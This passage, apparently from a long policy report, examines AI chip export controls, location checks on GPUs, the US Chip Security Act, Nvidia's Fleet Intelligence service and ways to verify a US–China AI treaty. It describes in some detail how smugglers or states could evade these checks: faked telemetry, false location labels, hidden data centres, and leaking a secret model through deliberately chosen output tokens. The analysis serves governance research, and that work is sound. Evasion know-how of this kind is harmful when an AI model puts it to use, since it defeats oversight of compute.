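A chip with remote attestation already has a secret key, a certificate and a way to sign a nonce, so supporters of the Act describe location verification as a small extension. Transformer cites Petrie, by then at the Future of Life Institute, who said Nvidia's documents show that the key is already in the processor. Transformer discloses that its publisher receives funding from the institute, and Petrie had designed a licensing scheme himself. But Gu and colleagues had found the key independently, so the claim does not depend on Petrie's statement.

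Location checks would mostly require additions outside the chip. The verifier needs landmark servers and a list of where each chip should be. The owner needs a program to pass messages to the GPU and has to let those messages through the data centre's firewall. A licence to run requires much more from the chip itself.

| | Remote attestation today | Location check | Licence to run |
|---|---|---|---|
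| What the chip does | Signs a nonce and a report on its firmware | Signs a nonce while a landmark times the reply | Looks for a valid licence before computing |
| If the owner refuses to take part | The customer keeps its data | The verifier marks the chip for investigation, and the chip keeps running | The chip stops when the licence runs out |
| If an attacker controls the verifier | False approvals | False approvals or alarms, and a list of locations | Licences for smugglers, or none for honest owners |

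The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, a Washington group that opposes the Act, warned that the location check could also expose American users. Nvidia sells the same chips in the United States, so an attacker who found a flaw in the program that runs the check might learn where the US military or a power company kept its GPUs. Any program that responds to outside messages can contain such a flaw. However, Nvidia could leave the program off in chips it sells to US customers, since the Act applied only to exports and transfers abroad.

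The group also argued that the study of altering smuggled chips would, in effect, lead manufacturers to install a kill switch. This was an overstatement, because Commerce would first have to find the idea workable. But the objection was fair at the time, since the May bill did allow the study to lead to a requirement, and Foster wanted that to happen. The July draft dropped that part of the study, which resolved most of the objection.

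Other objections concerned cost and speed. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy expected extra components, higher power consumption and slower chips. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, which the Washington think tank CSIS paid for out of general funds, noted that designing an advanced AI chip already costs more than $500 million. These objections matter for a chip with new security hardware. For a timed reply, CSIS's own estimates for firmware and a year of landmarks total less than 0.1 per cent of Nvidia's annual revenue from China. A chip that spent one full second a day answering would lose about 0.001 per cent of its working time.

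Trade associations had a stronger point about testing. In July 2025, several of them wrote to the House Foreign Affairs Committee asking for a full technical review before any law, as Transformer reported. One was the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents 99 per cent of the US industry by revenue, according to its vice-president, Isaacs (2025). The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replied that the associations opposed deployment and then complained that nobody had deployed the technology. That reply is a reasonable objection to demanding proof on a global scale, but a trial in a few willing data centres could have measured how many legitimate chips pass without needing a law.

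The Action Fund also says that the owner would control the software, and quotes Nvidia's post to argue that the software is therefore not a backdoor. But if the owner controls the software, a smuggler can switch it off, leaving inspectors and the law to respond. A government that wanted to disable a smuggled chip would have to take control away from the owner, and Nvidia's objection would then apply.

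### How far the Clipper comparison holds

Nvidia and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy both cited the Clipper chip as a warning, but both misdescribed its best-known flaw. That flaw, which Blaze found, let the telephone's own user keep the police from using the backdoor. Nvidia wrote that the chip's flaws could let malicious parties tamper with the software, and the policy group wrote that a flaw allowed unauthorised access through the backdoor.

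Clipper's actual flaw is a better argument against location checks than the one they described. Like Clipper, a location check might catch careless users but miss skilled ones, such as a state laboratory that had copied a chip's key.

The comparison also holds for trust abroad, because a check for smuggling, like Clipper, serves the US government rather than the buyer. CSIS notes that European and Asian firms sold alternatives to Clipper by promising privacy, and a chip maker outside the United States could do the same with GPUs that never report to a landmark. A central record of chips and their users would be worth stealing, as the database of Clipper keys would have been, though a thief would gain far less from the chip record.

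Under Clipper, the government held a copy of every chip's secret key, which it could use to decrypt calls. In a location check, the secret key stays in the GPU and the verifier needs only the public one, so neither the verifier nor anyone who steals the verifier's key can read the owner's data. Foster's licences resemble Clipper much more closely, because officials would hold a secret on which every chip depended and could use it against the chip's owner.

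Supporters go too far in the other direction when they dismiss worries about surveillance. The Action Fund says that location data would stay with companies unless there was a problem, but the 2025 drafts let Commerce verify locations itself, record where each exported chip was and who used it, and require licence holders to supply the information. The government could build a detailed map of other countries' data centres, though it would not learn what a chip was computing.

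### More exports or fewer customers

Supporters said chip makers would gain from the Act. Cotton said that with better security the United States could "continue to expand access to U.S. technology". The Center for AI Safety Action Fund said BIS otherwise has to choose between broad restrictions that push buyers towards Chinese chips and generous exports that smugglers exploit.

The argument is sound if location checks reduce smuggling enough. Suppose 5 per cent of the 20,000 chips sold to a country each year, or 1,000 chips, end up in China. If the checks halve that share, sales to the country can double to 40,000 chips and 1,000 will still end up in China. For smuggling to fall while sales double, the checks would have to cut the share by more than half. Nobody had measured how the checks would affect smuggling.

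Neither version of the Act required Commerce to relax export controls. The May bill asked for yearly recommendations on more flexible controls, and the July draft suggested faster licences for chips with extra security features. A manufacturer would therefore pay for the check immediately, while any relaxation depended on later decisions. The more likely benefit, as O'Gara and colleagues had suggested, was avoiding new controls, but it is harder to persuade shareholders of that benefit.

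Opponents predicted that buyers would switch to other suppliers. CSIS pointed to Spain, Portugal and Switzerland, which had reconsidered buying the American F-35 fighter partly because of concerns about US control through its software. That example is more relevant to off-switches than to location checks, because an air force fears that its aircraft will not fly. CSIS also thought companies in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel might benefit, but it named no chip of theirs that could replace Nvidia's.

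Chinese chips were the more likely alternative, but they were scarce. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund put Huawei's output at 200,000 AI chips a year, against estimated Chinese demand for 1.8 million H20s. Transformer reported that China was trying to triple production, but even that would meet only a third of the demand, leaving few chips for foreign buyers such as a data centre in Malaysia. The Action Fund's figures come from a campaign page and may be low. They still suggest that most foreign buyers would accept a location check for the next few years, and that the risk to Nvidia would grow as Huawei made more chips.

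CSIS treats the H20 affair as an early example of a backlash against built-in security features, but the affair is weak evidence of how other countries would behave. No one had demonstrated that the H20 had such a feature, and Beijing had other reasons to discourage its use. Geopolitechs reports that Chinese doubts about the chip rose sharply after US officials publicly called it outdated and said that selling it would hold back Huawei. The affair still shows that a proposal in Congress can hurt sales before any chip has changed.

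Both camps included businesses with money at stake. Nvidia profits from selling a chip even if a later buyer smuggles it, and the trade associations represent companies that would have to pay for the checks. On the other side, GeoComply sells location checks, and six companies that track shipments of sensitive technology later endorsed the Act, according to Perlo's *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* (2026).

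Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment had a different doubt, telling Transformer that location verification makes sense only while the US government wants to restrict China's access to chips, which it may not want for much longer. Every sale that Washington permits, as it had with the H20, reduces the demand for smuggled chips. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips were still banned, however, and Cotton continued to press for checks where he thought smuggling was worst. On 30 October he wrote to the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, about chips passing through Malaysia. In the letter, summarised in *Cotton to Lutnick* (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, 2025), he urged Lutnick to work with industry on technology to prevent diversion there, without waiting for Congress to pass the Act.

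## 2023 to 2026: verifying an agreement between rival states

Cotton wanted location checks because the US government does not trust many of the companies that buy American chips. A treaty would need checks in both directions. Suppose the United States and China agreed that neither would train a model above a certain size, or release one widely before testing it. Each would want to confirm that the other was complying, and would have to let its rival learn something about its own data centres. Under a treaty, unlike an export control, the chip owner's government has accepted the check and can withdraw from it.

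### The nuclear comparison

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, compared verifying an AI treaty with verifying nuclear arms control. In both cases, inspectors have to cover governments and companies, protect secrets, count items with both peaceful and military uses across a whole country, and catch well-funded opponents. Baker expected states to accept less expense and intrusion for AI, because it was a fairly low security priority in 2023. He concluded that, with certain preparations, the foreseeable problems would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors had managed. Much of the later research concerns what those preparations would be.

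Nuclear inspectors could often measure what a treaty banned. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives the example of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25. The two looked the same from outside, so experts built a detector that distinguished them by the neutrons coming from their warheads. The paper argues that no comparable instrument can detect a harmful outcome from AI in advance. This is a fair objection to a treaty that bans dangerous models. A treaty could instead limit something measurable, such as the number of operations in a training run, but this would work only to the extent that the number predicts how dangerous a model is.

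Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, adds that border posts can detect radiation from nuclear material, but chips give off no such signal. People can also copy a trained model without anything going missing from an inventory.

### What a verifier would have to establish

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, divides the problem into four parts. It covers only work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months, because checks on smaller projects would intrude on far more people. Under its scheme, each state declares its large stocks of chips and what it uses them for.

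| What the verifier must establish | How a state might cheat | How the verifier could check |
|---|---|---|
| The state has declared all its large stocks of chips | Build a data centre that is on no list | Follow sampled chips from the factory to the scrapyard; inspect suspicious sites |
| The declared work is what the chips really did | Supply false records of a training run | Recompute samples on chips that both sides trust |
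| The declared work obeys the rules | Declare a model openly and hope nobody notices that it skipped a required test | Run the test on the declared model |
| The declared chips did no other work | Hide a training run in a known data centre | Record network traffic or power use and compare it with the declarations |

A state that wants to cheat will look for the weakest of these checks. If the verifier has a 99 per cent chance of spotting false records but only a 20 per cent chance of finding a hidden data centre, the state will build a hidden data centre rather than falsify its records.

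*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), recommends counting chips by tracking them instead of searching for secret buildings, because the supply chain is narrow and developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites. Ansari cites start-ups that trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. Scher and Thiergart therefore think a verifier might have to watch fairly small data centres too. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if the host government let them in.

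Power meters could help with the last row of the table. The verifier would use their readings to estimate how much computing a data centre had done, then subtract the declared work. However, Baker and colleagues expect this method to have sizeable errors. In a data centre with 100,000 H100s, which provide 72 million chip-hours in a month, a 5 per cent error could leave 3.6 million chip-hours unexplained. At full speed, the chips could perform about 1.3 × 10^25 operations in that time, more than the 10^25 threshold above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk. The method could therefore miss a training run of that size, although it would reveal one that used half the data centre's capacity.

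Three of the six verification layers that Baker and colleagues propose rely on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and ordinary spying. These need no new hardware, and a secret project would have many potential informants. OpenAI's GPT-4 paper credits 287 contributors, and Google's Gemini paper 1,254. But a government could pick a small, loyal team and watch it closely, and Baker and colleagues expect AI systems to reduce the number of people such a project needs.

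A treaty that limited only computing power would also weaken as algorithms improved. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) therefore examines how states might verify limits on the research itself. It lists 28 possible methods, including search warrants and reviews of training code, though Scher warns that some are not ready and others may be undesirable. Governments would probably find it much harder to accept foreign officials reading their researchers' code than counting their chips.

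### Whose chip can both sides trust?

The most direct way to learn what a chip has computed is to have the chip sign a record of it. Baker and colleagues rank these on-chip records as the most informative verification layer but also the one with the worst security problems. In an agreement between the United States and China, each side would have to trust the other's chip maker. China would rely on keys certified by Nvidia, although its regulator summoned the company in 2025 over alleged backdoors. The United States would rely on keys from Huawei, which has also developed a form of confidential computing.

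A flaw in the chips would be expensive to fix because makers usually cannot repair faulty hardware after selling it. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion. They also cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential-computing and root-of-trust technologies.

The alternative is to leave the AI chips unchanged and monitor them with separate, simpler devices. Both governments could agree on an open design, scan the finished devices and take a random sample apart. If a device was faulty, they could replace it without scrapping the AI chips. FlexHEG's guarantee processor is a similar idea. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposed a "digital perimeter" around a whole cluster, which would commit its operator to a record of the traffic. The study covered five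 families of possible agreement, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, where Harack works. IAPS, two of whose researchers contributed, notes that the study made deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics.

### Record the traffic, then recompute a sample

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, worked out a device for such a perimeter. Their example is a data centre that answers requests to a language model. Together with a cluster of the kind that Baker and colleagues describe, it gives the following procedure:

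1. Every cable between the data centre and the outside world passes through a gateway. Inspectors watch the building to make sure there are no other cables.
2. The gateway hashes the contents of the traffic in both directions and sends only the hashes to the verifier. The operator keeps the original data.
3. Weeks or months later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random.
4. The operator takes the matching requests and answers, along with the declared model, to a small separate cluster that both sides have secured.
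5. Computers there confirm that the data match the hashes. They then run the requests through the declared model and compare its answers with those that left the data centre.
6. The verifier learns whether each sample passed.

The toy hash from earlier shows why the operator needs to pass both checks in the fifth step. Suppose the declared model triples a number and keeps the last two digits, so it should answer 23 when it receives 41. The operator has secretly substituted a different model, which answers 58. The gateway hashes the request and the answer together. It computes 7 × 41 + 58 = 345, squares that to get 119,025, and sends the verifier the last three digits, 025. If the operator presents the answer it actually sent, 58, the hash matches but the declared model gives 23. If it presents 23 instead, the hash is 100, which does not match.

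If one record in a thousand is false, a sample of 3,200 records has a 96 per cent chance of including at least one false record, according to Shavit's sampling formula. This holds for any volume of traffic.

Neither side has to trust the gateway's processors, and the scheme uses no certificate from a chip maker. An optical splitter, a passive component that divides a beam of light, gives the operator a copy of everything that goes to the verifier. The operator can recompute the hashes and confirm that the verifier is receiving nothing else. The verifier has splitters too, so it can check that the operator hasn't altered the hashes on the way.

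The gateway also has to remove hidden messages. Internet traffic contains fields that a computer may fill with any number, and an operator could use them to smuggle out data. The gateway overwrites these fields with random numbers, but whoever chose the numbers could hide messages in them, so the operator and the verifier generate them together. Each commits to a number before seeing the other's, so neither can control the result. They then reveal both numbers and write a 1 wherever the digits differ and a 0 wherever they match. For example, 1011 and 0110 give 1101. The gateway also releases data on a fixed schedule, since an operator could otherwise send a message by varying the gaps between packets.

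The verifier supplies and guards the computers in the separate cluster, so the operator cannot rig the recomputation. The operator controls the room around them. It blocks cables and radio signals, supervises the staff and checks them as they leave, so the verifier cannot carry off the model.

### What the design hides and what it misses

The verifier sees hashes, their arrival times and the results for its samples, but not the model, the customers' requests or the training methods. This supports the claim in *AI Verification* (Harack 2026) that states and companies would not have to expose their secrets. But the operator takes on a new risk, because it must store all the traffic for as long as the agreement requires, and that archive would be valuable to a thief.

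The largest leak that Cankaya and colleagues identify is in the model's own answers. Language models choose their words partly at random. The verifier can require the operator to record the source of the randomness, but the recomputation still has to tolerate a few mismatched words, for the same reason that Shavit's re-run training segments match only approximately. An operator could exploit that tolerance by choosing words that encode a message. Each token (a word or fragment of a word) could carry only about 0.1 bits, but a cluster of 200,000 GPUs producing 2,000 tokens a second each could leak 40 million bits a second, enough to send out a secretly trained one-terabyte model in less than three days.

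That is a worst case, in which the cluster runs at full capacity and the operator controls every answer. It is still a serious weakness, because a large part of the gateway's purpose is to stop a secret model from leaving. The remedy is to make recomputation exact, and Cankaya and colleagues report progress on this. The Chinese company DeepSeek has published software that its developers say makes a large model's output repeatable with little loss of speed.

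Other leaks are much smaller. An operator could pretend that a machine had failed in the middle of an answer and use the point where the answer stopped to encode a message. With 96 failures a day at 13 bits each, leaking one terabyte this way would take more than 17 million years, but a short message, such as the outcome of a secret experiment, would take minutes or hours.

The gateway also cannot detect secret work whose results stay inside the data centre. Detecting that work would require power meters or extra taps on the links between chips. Baker and colleagues warn that tapping all of those links would mean redesigning some of the data centre's most advanced hardware. The gateway would not reveal an undeclared second data centre either, so the verifier would still need the chip count.

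None of this exists as a working system. Cankaya and colleagues tested the traffic-cleaning part in a software simulation at about 39 million bits a second, while a typical cable at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion. Other researchers have built similar cleaning devices that run at that higher speed, so the gap looks like an engineering problem. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

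The shared cluster may be harder to build. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computers "a tall order". The verifier would ideally rerun the work on the type of chip that originally ran it, but the rival state's industry might have made that chip and hidden something in it. Baker and colleagues suggest that the operator could convert its software to run on the verifier's hardware. Simulating the original chip is another option, though one expert told them it would take roughly 10,000 times as much computing.

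### Ansari's twenty mechanisms

Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, reviewed published proposals for controlling AI through hardware. He grouped them into 20 mechanisms, seven for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement, and rated how ready each was for use.

| Rating | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Products or working prototypes exist | On-site inspection, cloud billing records, export controls |
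| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Location checks by software, a register of chips |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, but nobody has a working prototype | Counting operations on the chip, proof of training, off-switches |
| Speculative | Only a concept | Training runs that several states must approve cryptographically |

He then judged how useful each mechanism would be for domestic regulation, agreements between two states, a treaty among many states, and voluntary action by industry. His main finding is that the mechanisms a treaty needs most are the least mature. Domestic regulators can do much of their work with cloud companies' records and identity checks on customers, whereas a treaty body would want on-chip counters and proof of training.

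The ratings are one person's reading of the literature. Ansari acknowledges that he did not consult a panel of experts or commission an independent review, and that companies or intelligence agencies may be further ahead than their publications suggest. Some of his evidence was also out of date. In April 2026, relying on a 2024 paper, he described confidential computing across several GPUs as a feature of a future generation, although Nvidia's Blackwell chips already supported it. This probably doesn't change his rating of the technology, because he was asking whether it could withstand a hostile government, and the attacks of 2025 and 2026 suggest that it could not.

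His tables also contradict the simplest version of the finding. He considers on-site inspection central to treaty verification and rates it as deployable now. Power monitoring and controls on chip-making equipment also suit a treaty and are partly deployable, and a chip register is near-term. He counts off-switches among the things a treaty most needs, but nuclear treaties have worked even though, as he notes, the International Atomic Energy Agency has never been able to switch off a reactor. If off-switches are optional, the gap is narrower than he suggests. His 20 mechanisms also do not include a network gateway like Cankaya's.

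It would be more accurate to say that inspectors could soon count and locate chips, but nobody can yet show a suspicious rival what the chips have computed. Scher and Thiergart independently reached much the same view. They judged that most methods needed years of research, but that physical access could often substitute for missing technology. The general finding is therefore well supported, though the individual ratings are best read as informed opinion.

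*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a later taxonomy, assesses only technical feasibility and sets aside legal, commercial and sovereignty problems. That makes its ratings easier to interpret, but it leaves out objections that might stop a government from signing an agreement. Ansari includes some of these objections, rating remote disablement as a research problem in engineering but as politically speculative.

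He also warns that time is short, because CNAS estimates that secure chips would take years to develop and spread. A few allied countries dominate advanced chip-making today, which lets them insist on new features, but he sketches illustrative scenarios in which they lose this leverage between about 2032 and 2036. Losing it would be a problem whatever the date, because a treaty cannot easily require a feature in chips made in a country that has not signed it.

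### Controls that exclude China, and a treaty that needs it

Ansari's plan moves from domestic rules to enforcement between two states and then to a treaty, a sequence he compares to the history of nuclear arms control. He models the middle stage on US export controls on China. The comparison is weak here because Washington and Moscow both agreed to their early treaties, while the United States imposed its chip controls without China's agreement. It is therefore not obvious that one stage leads to the next.

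There is a good case that enforcing export controls could help prepare for verifying an agreement between rival states. To stop smuggling, the US government needs a register of chips, a way to locate them and inspectors who can recognize a tampered server. A treaty body would need all of these to count chips. Scher and Thiergart point out that export controls also keep most advanced chips in fewer countries, so fewer governments would have to cooperate. The controls also give the United States something to offer China. Baker and colleagues suggest that if a verifier could check how exported chips were used, the United States might not need to ban sales to whole countries. China would then have a commercial reason to accept inspections.

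The opposing argument is that the controls encourage China to build chips that no shared system covers. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues in which very strict controls backfire by speeding up the rival's innovation. A model can show only that this is possible, and the studies he cites disagree about how far behind China is. One puts an independent Chinese industry years or decades away, while another describes Chinese chips approaching parity with recent Western designs. China also wanted its own chip industry for other reasons, so it's hard to say how much the controls added. But a register based on Nvidia's certificates would miss every Chinese-made chip. A treaty would also need inspectors in Chinese chip factories, and China would have little reason to let them in for a system that began as a way to deny it chips.

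Smuggling also complicates verification, because under a treaty China would have to declare every large stock of chips, including those that reached it in breach of US law. An honest declaration could identify the buyers and help prosecutors trace the dealers who supplied them. Without some form of amnesty, Chinese companies would have a strong reason to omit those chips, and the verifier would start with a false total.

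Recomputation would require a change in the export controls. If China were checking American data centres, its inspectors would want to supply and guard the computers in the shared cluster. To recompute American work exactly, they would need the same Nvidia chips, including any that the United States still refused to sell them. An exemption seems reasonable because a small cluster would add little to China's computing power, but Congress might disagree.

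The export controls probably make chips easier to count but consent harder to obtain. How much of the work carries over to a treaty depends on who can use the tools. A landmark server or a network gateway could work as well for a joint body as for BIS, and a gateway works regardless of who made the chips behind it. A licence that only the US government can issue would be almost useless in a treaty, because China would have no reason to accept it.

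### What the two governments have said

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a regular dialogue on AI, with the next exchange due by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In the announcements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the two countries promise an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents, but do not mention verification. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that the two sides expected to share good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). Sharing test methods is a much smaller step than letting a rival confirm the results. Experts who spoke to VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the two countries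 to create a system for notifying each other of incidents, not a broader agreement on governing AI.

The "Pacing the Frontier" letter appears to ask governments to help develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. This description comes from Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, a post that argues for verification research and seems to be paraphrasing the letter. Amodo identifies these tools with verification technology. On that account, the letter does not choose a design for them.

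## December 2025 to December 2026: from optional software to a condition of sale

In December 2025, TRT World reported that Nvidia had privately demonstrated software that could estimate a chip's location and that customers could choose to install. According to an Nvidia official, the software would use the chips' confidential-computing functions and the delay in their communication with Nvidia's servers. IAPS had proposed a similar method in 2024. The software would probably come first to Blackwell chips, and Nvidia was exploring ways to support the older Hopper and Ampere generations.

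Nvidia was more guarded in public. Its announcement described an optional service for monitoring large numbers of GPUs and repeated that the GPUs had no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. Tom's Hardware noted that the company had not formally confirmed that the software could find a chip's physical location. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026) reports that Nvidia did tell Reuters it could show which country a chip was in, but would not say whether this would help against smuggling.

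### Licences for the H200

In the same week, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to China. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same processor, so its performance score is also about 15,800, more than six times that of the H20.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes licensing records that the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, about six times CNAS's median estimate of the number smuggled in 2024. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon now counts among China's military companies. As of May neither Nvidia nor AMD had delivered any of the approved chips, and Nvidia says it has since stopped sending the H200 to China.

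If the chips had shipped, BIS would have learned very little from timing their replies to landmark servers. Commerce had approved about two dozen specific companies as buyers or server assemblers. A chip that moved from Tencent to a military laboratory in the same city would reply about as quickly from either address. To detect such a move, BIS would have needed inspections or reliable records of who was using each chip.

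### What Fleet Intelligence does

In May 2026 Nvidia made the software generally available under the name Fleet Intelligence. A data centre operator installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. The agent sends readings to a cloud service that Nvidia runs, and the operator sees them on a dashboard. The readings include each GPU's power use, temperature and memory errors, as well as faults in the links between GPUs. The service is free, and Nvidia says it draws on experience with hundreds of thousands of GPUs in the company's own cloud.

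The agent is read-only, so it collects data about the machine but does not change its settings. Nvidia has published the source code so that customers can confirm this, and they can check what the agent collects by having it write a sample of its output to a local file. The design fits Nvidia's 2025 position, which rejected kill switches but accepted optional, user-controlled monitoring. As Nvidia describes the agent, nobody can use it to shut down a smuggled chip.

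Once a day, or whenever the operator asks, the agent collects a signed attestation report from each GPU and sends it to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service, which returns a pass or a fail. Nvidia presents this to operators as a way to find GPUs with altered or outdated firmware. An export official could use the same check to confirm that a particular, genuine GPU had responded that day.

However, the daily check does not cover Hopper chips, which include the H100 and the H200, the two models in the Texas smuggling case. For a Hopper chip, the service has only the agent's readings, and the agent runs on a server that the owner controls. An owner who had sold an H100 could write a program that sent plausible temperatures and the chip's serial number as if the chip were still there. Nvidia might notice something odd in the data, but it would not be expecting a signature from the chip, so the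 lack of one would not reveal the fraud.

### Measured or declared

The dashboard groups servers by "compute zone", which Nvidia describes as a group of machines that the operator has enrolled in the same physical or cloud location. According to Nvidia's installation documents, the zone is an optional label that the operator can enter when enrolling a server. The agent stores the label on that server. If an operator labelled a machine in Shenzhen "Kuala Lumpur", the dashboard would presumably list it under Kuala Lumpur.

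Nvidia's May announcement did not mention signal delay. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) states that the service uses communication delays to assess whether chips are in authorised places, but this may only repeat what the Nvidia official said a year earlier. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), Nvidia has not said exactly how it will verify locations during government audits.

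The public documents therefore show only that the location is declared. Nvidia may also be timing the connection, but reading the agent's code would not show whether it is, because a server can time the replies of any program it communicates with. If Nvidia does time them, it has not published the number of its landmark servers, the distances they can establish, or how often chips that are in their declared location fail the check.

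The difference would matter in a simple smuggling case. Suppose a company in Kuala Lumpur enrols 125 Blackwell servers, ships ten of them to Shenzhen and reconnects them there. If the service relies on labels, the dashboard still shows 125 servers in Kuala Lumpur. The ten also pass their daily integrity check, because the GPUs are genuine and nobody has altered the firmware. Their internet addresses would change, but the company could hide that by sending the traffic through a computer in Malaysia. The delay would be harder to hide, because a request from a landmark in Singapore and the signed reply from Shenzhen take at least 26 milliseconds in total.

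The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law had argued against the Chip Security Act by warning that an owner can easily falsify a location that a device reports about itself. That objection applies much more strongly to a label than to a timed signature. Fleet Intelligence is a convenient way for an honest company to list its chips, but Nvidia would have to measure the chips' location to catch a company that lies about it.

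### The committee votes 42–0

On 26 March 2026 the Foreign Affairs Committee of the U.S. House of Representatives voted 42–0 to send a revised Chip Security Act to the full House. The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, opposed the bill that month and called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). In a March letter, available from the Office of Senator Tom Cotton, the Act's sponsors conceded that "no tool is foolproof" but argued that smugglers' methods of concealment required new means of detection.

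The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) put the cost to the government at $12 million from 2026 to 2031. That is about $2 million a year, which is below the low end of IAPS's 2025 estimate for running landmark servers. Companies would presumably have to pay for most of the checking.

In June, Bill Huizenga offered a longer version, with one important phrase changed, as an amendment to the House's annual defence bill. The committee's text, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would require exported chips to have, "to the maximum extent practicable", a mechanism for reliably verifying whether someone had diverted them. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would require one only "to the extent consistent with the recommendations" in a report that the Commerce Department would write first. If the report recommended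 a yearly audit for most buyers, a yearly audit would satisfy the law.

### The June text against the 2025 bill

Under the June amendment, Commerce would begin an assessment on the day the Act became law. It would consult industry and outside experts, estimate the cost of each method and report to Congress within 210 days. It would propose regulations within 270 days and issue a final rule within a year. This schedule would give officials time to learn how often legitimate chips fail a check, though the amendment does not require a trial. The trade associations had wanted to know that failure rate before any law was passed.

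| | Bill of May 2025 | Amendment of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the checks | 180 days | One year, after an assessment |
| What a check must establish | Where the chip is | Whether someone has illegally diverted it to a destination of concern |
| When companies must tell BIS | When they have credible information about diversion or tampering | When a check cannot rule out diversion, if Commerce decides to require such reports |
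| Stronger security features | Commerce must require those it judges appropriate | Commerce may require them |
| Who must supply information for the chip record | Licence holders | Anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding or distributing an exported chip |

A "destination of concern" is a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or any other country that Commerce names. This closes the 2025 bill's gap for sales that needed no licence, because the check now has to show only that the chip has not gone to a destination of concern. A company that quietly moved its chips from Malaysia to Thailand would pass, even though the chips might later be shipped on from there.

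The new trigger for reports is also an improvement, if Commerce uses it. In 2025, a chip's failure to reply might not have counted, on its own, as credible information about diversion. Under the June text, that failure could itself lead to a report, after the company had a reasonable time to repair the mechanism or explain the problem. The delay would help an honest buyer who had not yet unpacked the servers.

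The wider duty to supply information could also help officials trace a chip through several resellers, because Commerce could require each one to say where the chip went next. A shell company might lie or close, but officials would still know which company answered last.

Commerce could accept regular audits of the buyer's site, timed replies to a landmark server, or any other method that shows with "significant confidence" that the chip has not been diverted. It could also accept what the amendment calls an attestation, which here means a company's own statement that its chips are all accounted for, not a signed report from a chip. The company would normally be American or the subsidiary of an American one, and would have to keep continuous control of the chips' operation, repair and disposal. This option is reasonable for a large US cloud company with a data centre in Malaysia, because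 it has far more to lose from a false statement than a shell company would.

Commerce could require different methods in different regions and from different companies, which is valuable because the risk varies widely. For example, officials could demand timed replies from new AI data centres in Southeast Asia and accept audits in Western Europe. They could also accept audits everywhere, because the amendment does not require them to use the chips' keys.

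Rehman, who claims no legal experience, noticed a weakness in the audits. They must be "periodic", but neither the committee's text nor the June amendment requires them to be random or unannounced. A company that knows the date can set out dummy hardware or borrow another company's servers for the day. An auditor could detect both tricks by having each GPU sign a nonce on the spot and comparing its identity with the sales record. Commerce could choose to require this check in its rule.

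The amendment keeps the 2025 assurances that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a kill switch, geofencing (a restriction on where a chip will work) or physical changes to hardware. It exempts chips in the United States and those not meant for data centres. Commerce could waive a requirement only if it placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and was inconsistent with national security, and if other export powers had failed to deal with competing foreign chips. Commerce would also have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis. A president who wanted to abandon the checks would probably find it easier to write a weak rule than to justify a waiver.

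Ten days before the date on the amendment, six shipment-tracking companies wrote to congressional leaders in support of the Act. According to Perlo, they argued that it would make American chip companies more competitive and close important loopholes in the export controls. The companies might also win business from the Act, since the amendment leaves room for other tracking methods.

The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the Act, accepted that owners can deceive checks in software or firmware more easily than checks in tamper-proof hardware. But it thought the software and firmware checks would still deter the largest diversions, because a smuggler would have to fake the locations of many thousands of chips. This argument is persuasive for chips that sign with individual keys, but much less so for labels, which a smuggler could change for a whole data centre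 with a short script.

### Megaspeed and the private assurance

Nvidia was still minimising the problem in early October. According to Infobae, it told MIT Technology Review that officials and the press had found only an insignificant amount of diversion compared with the computing capacity China already had.

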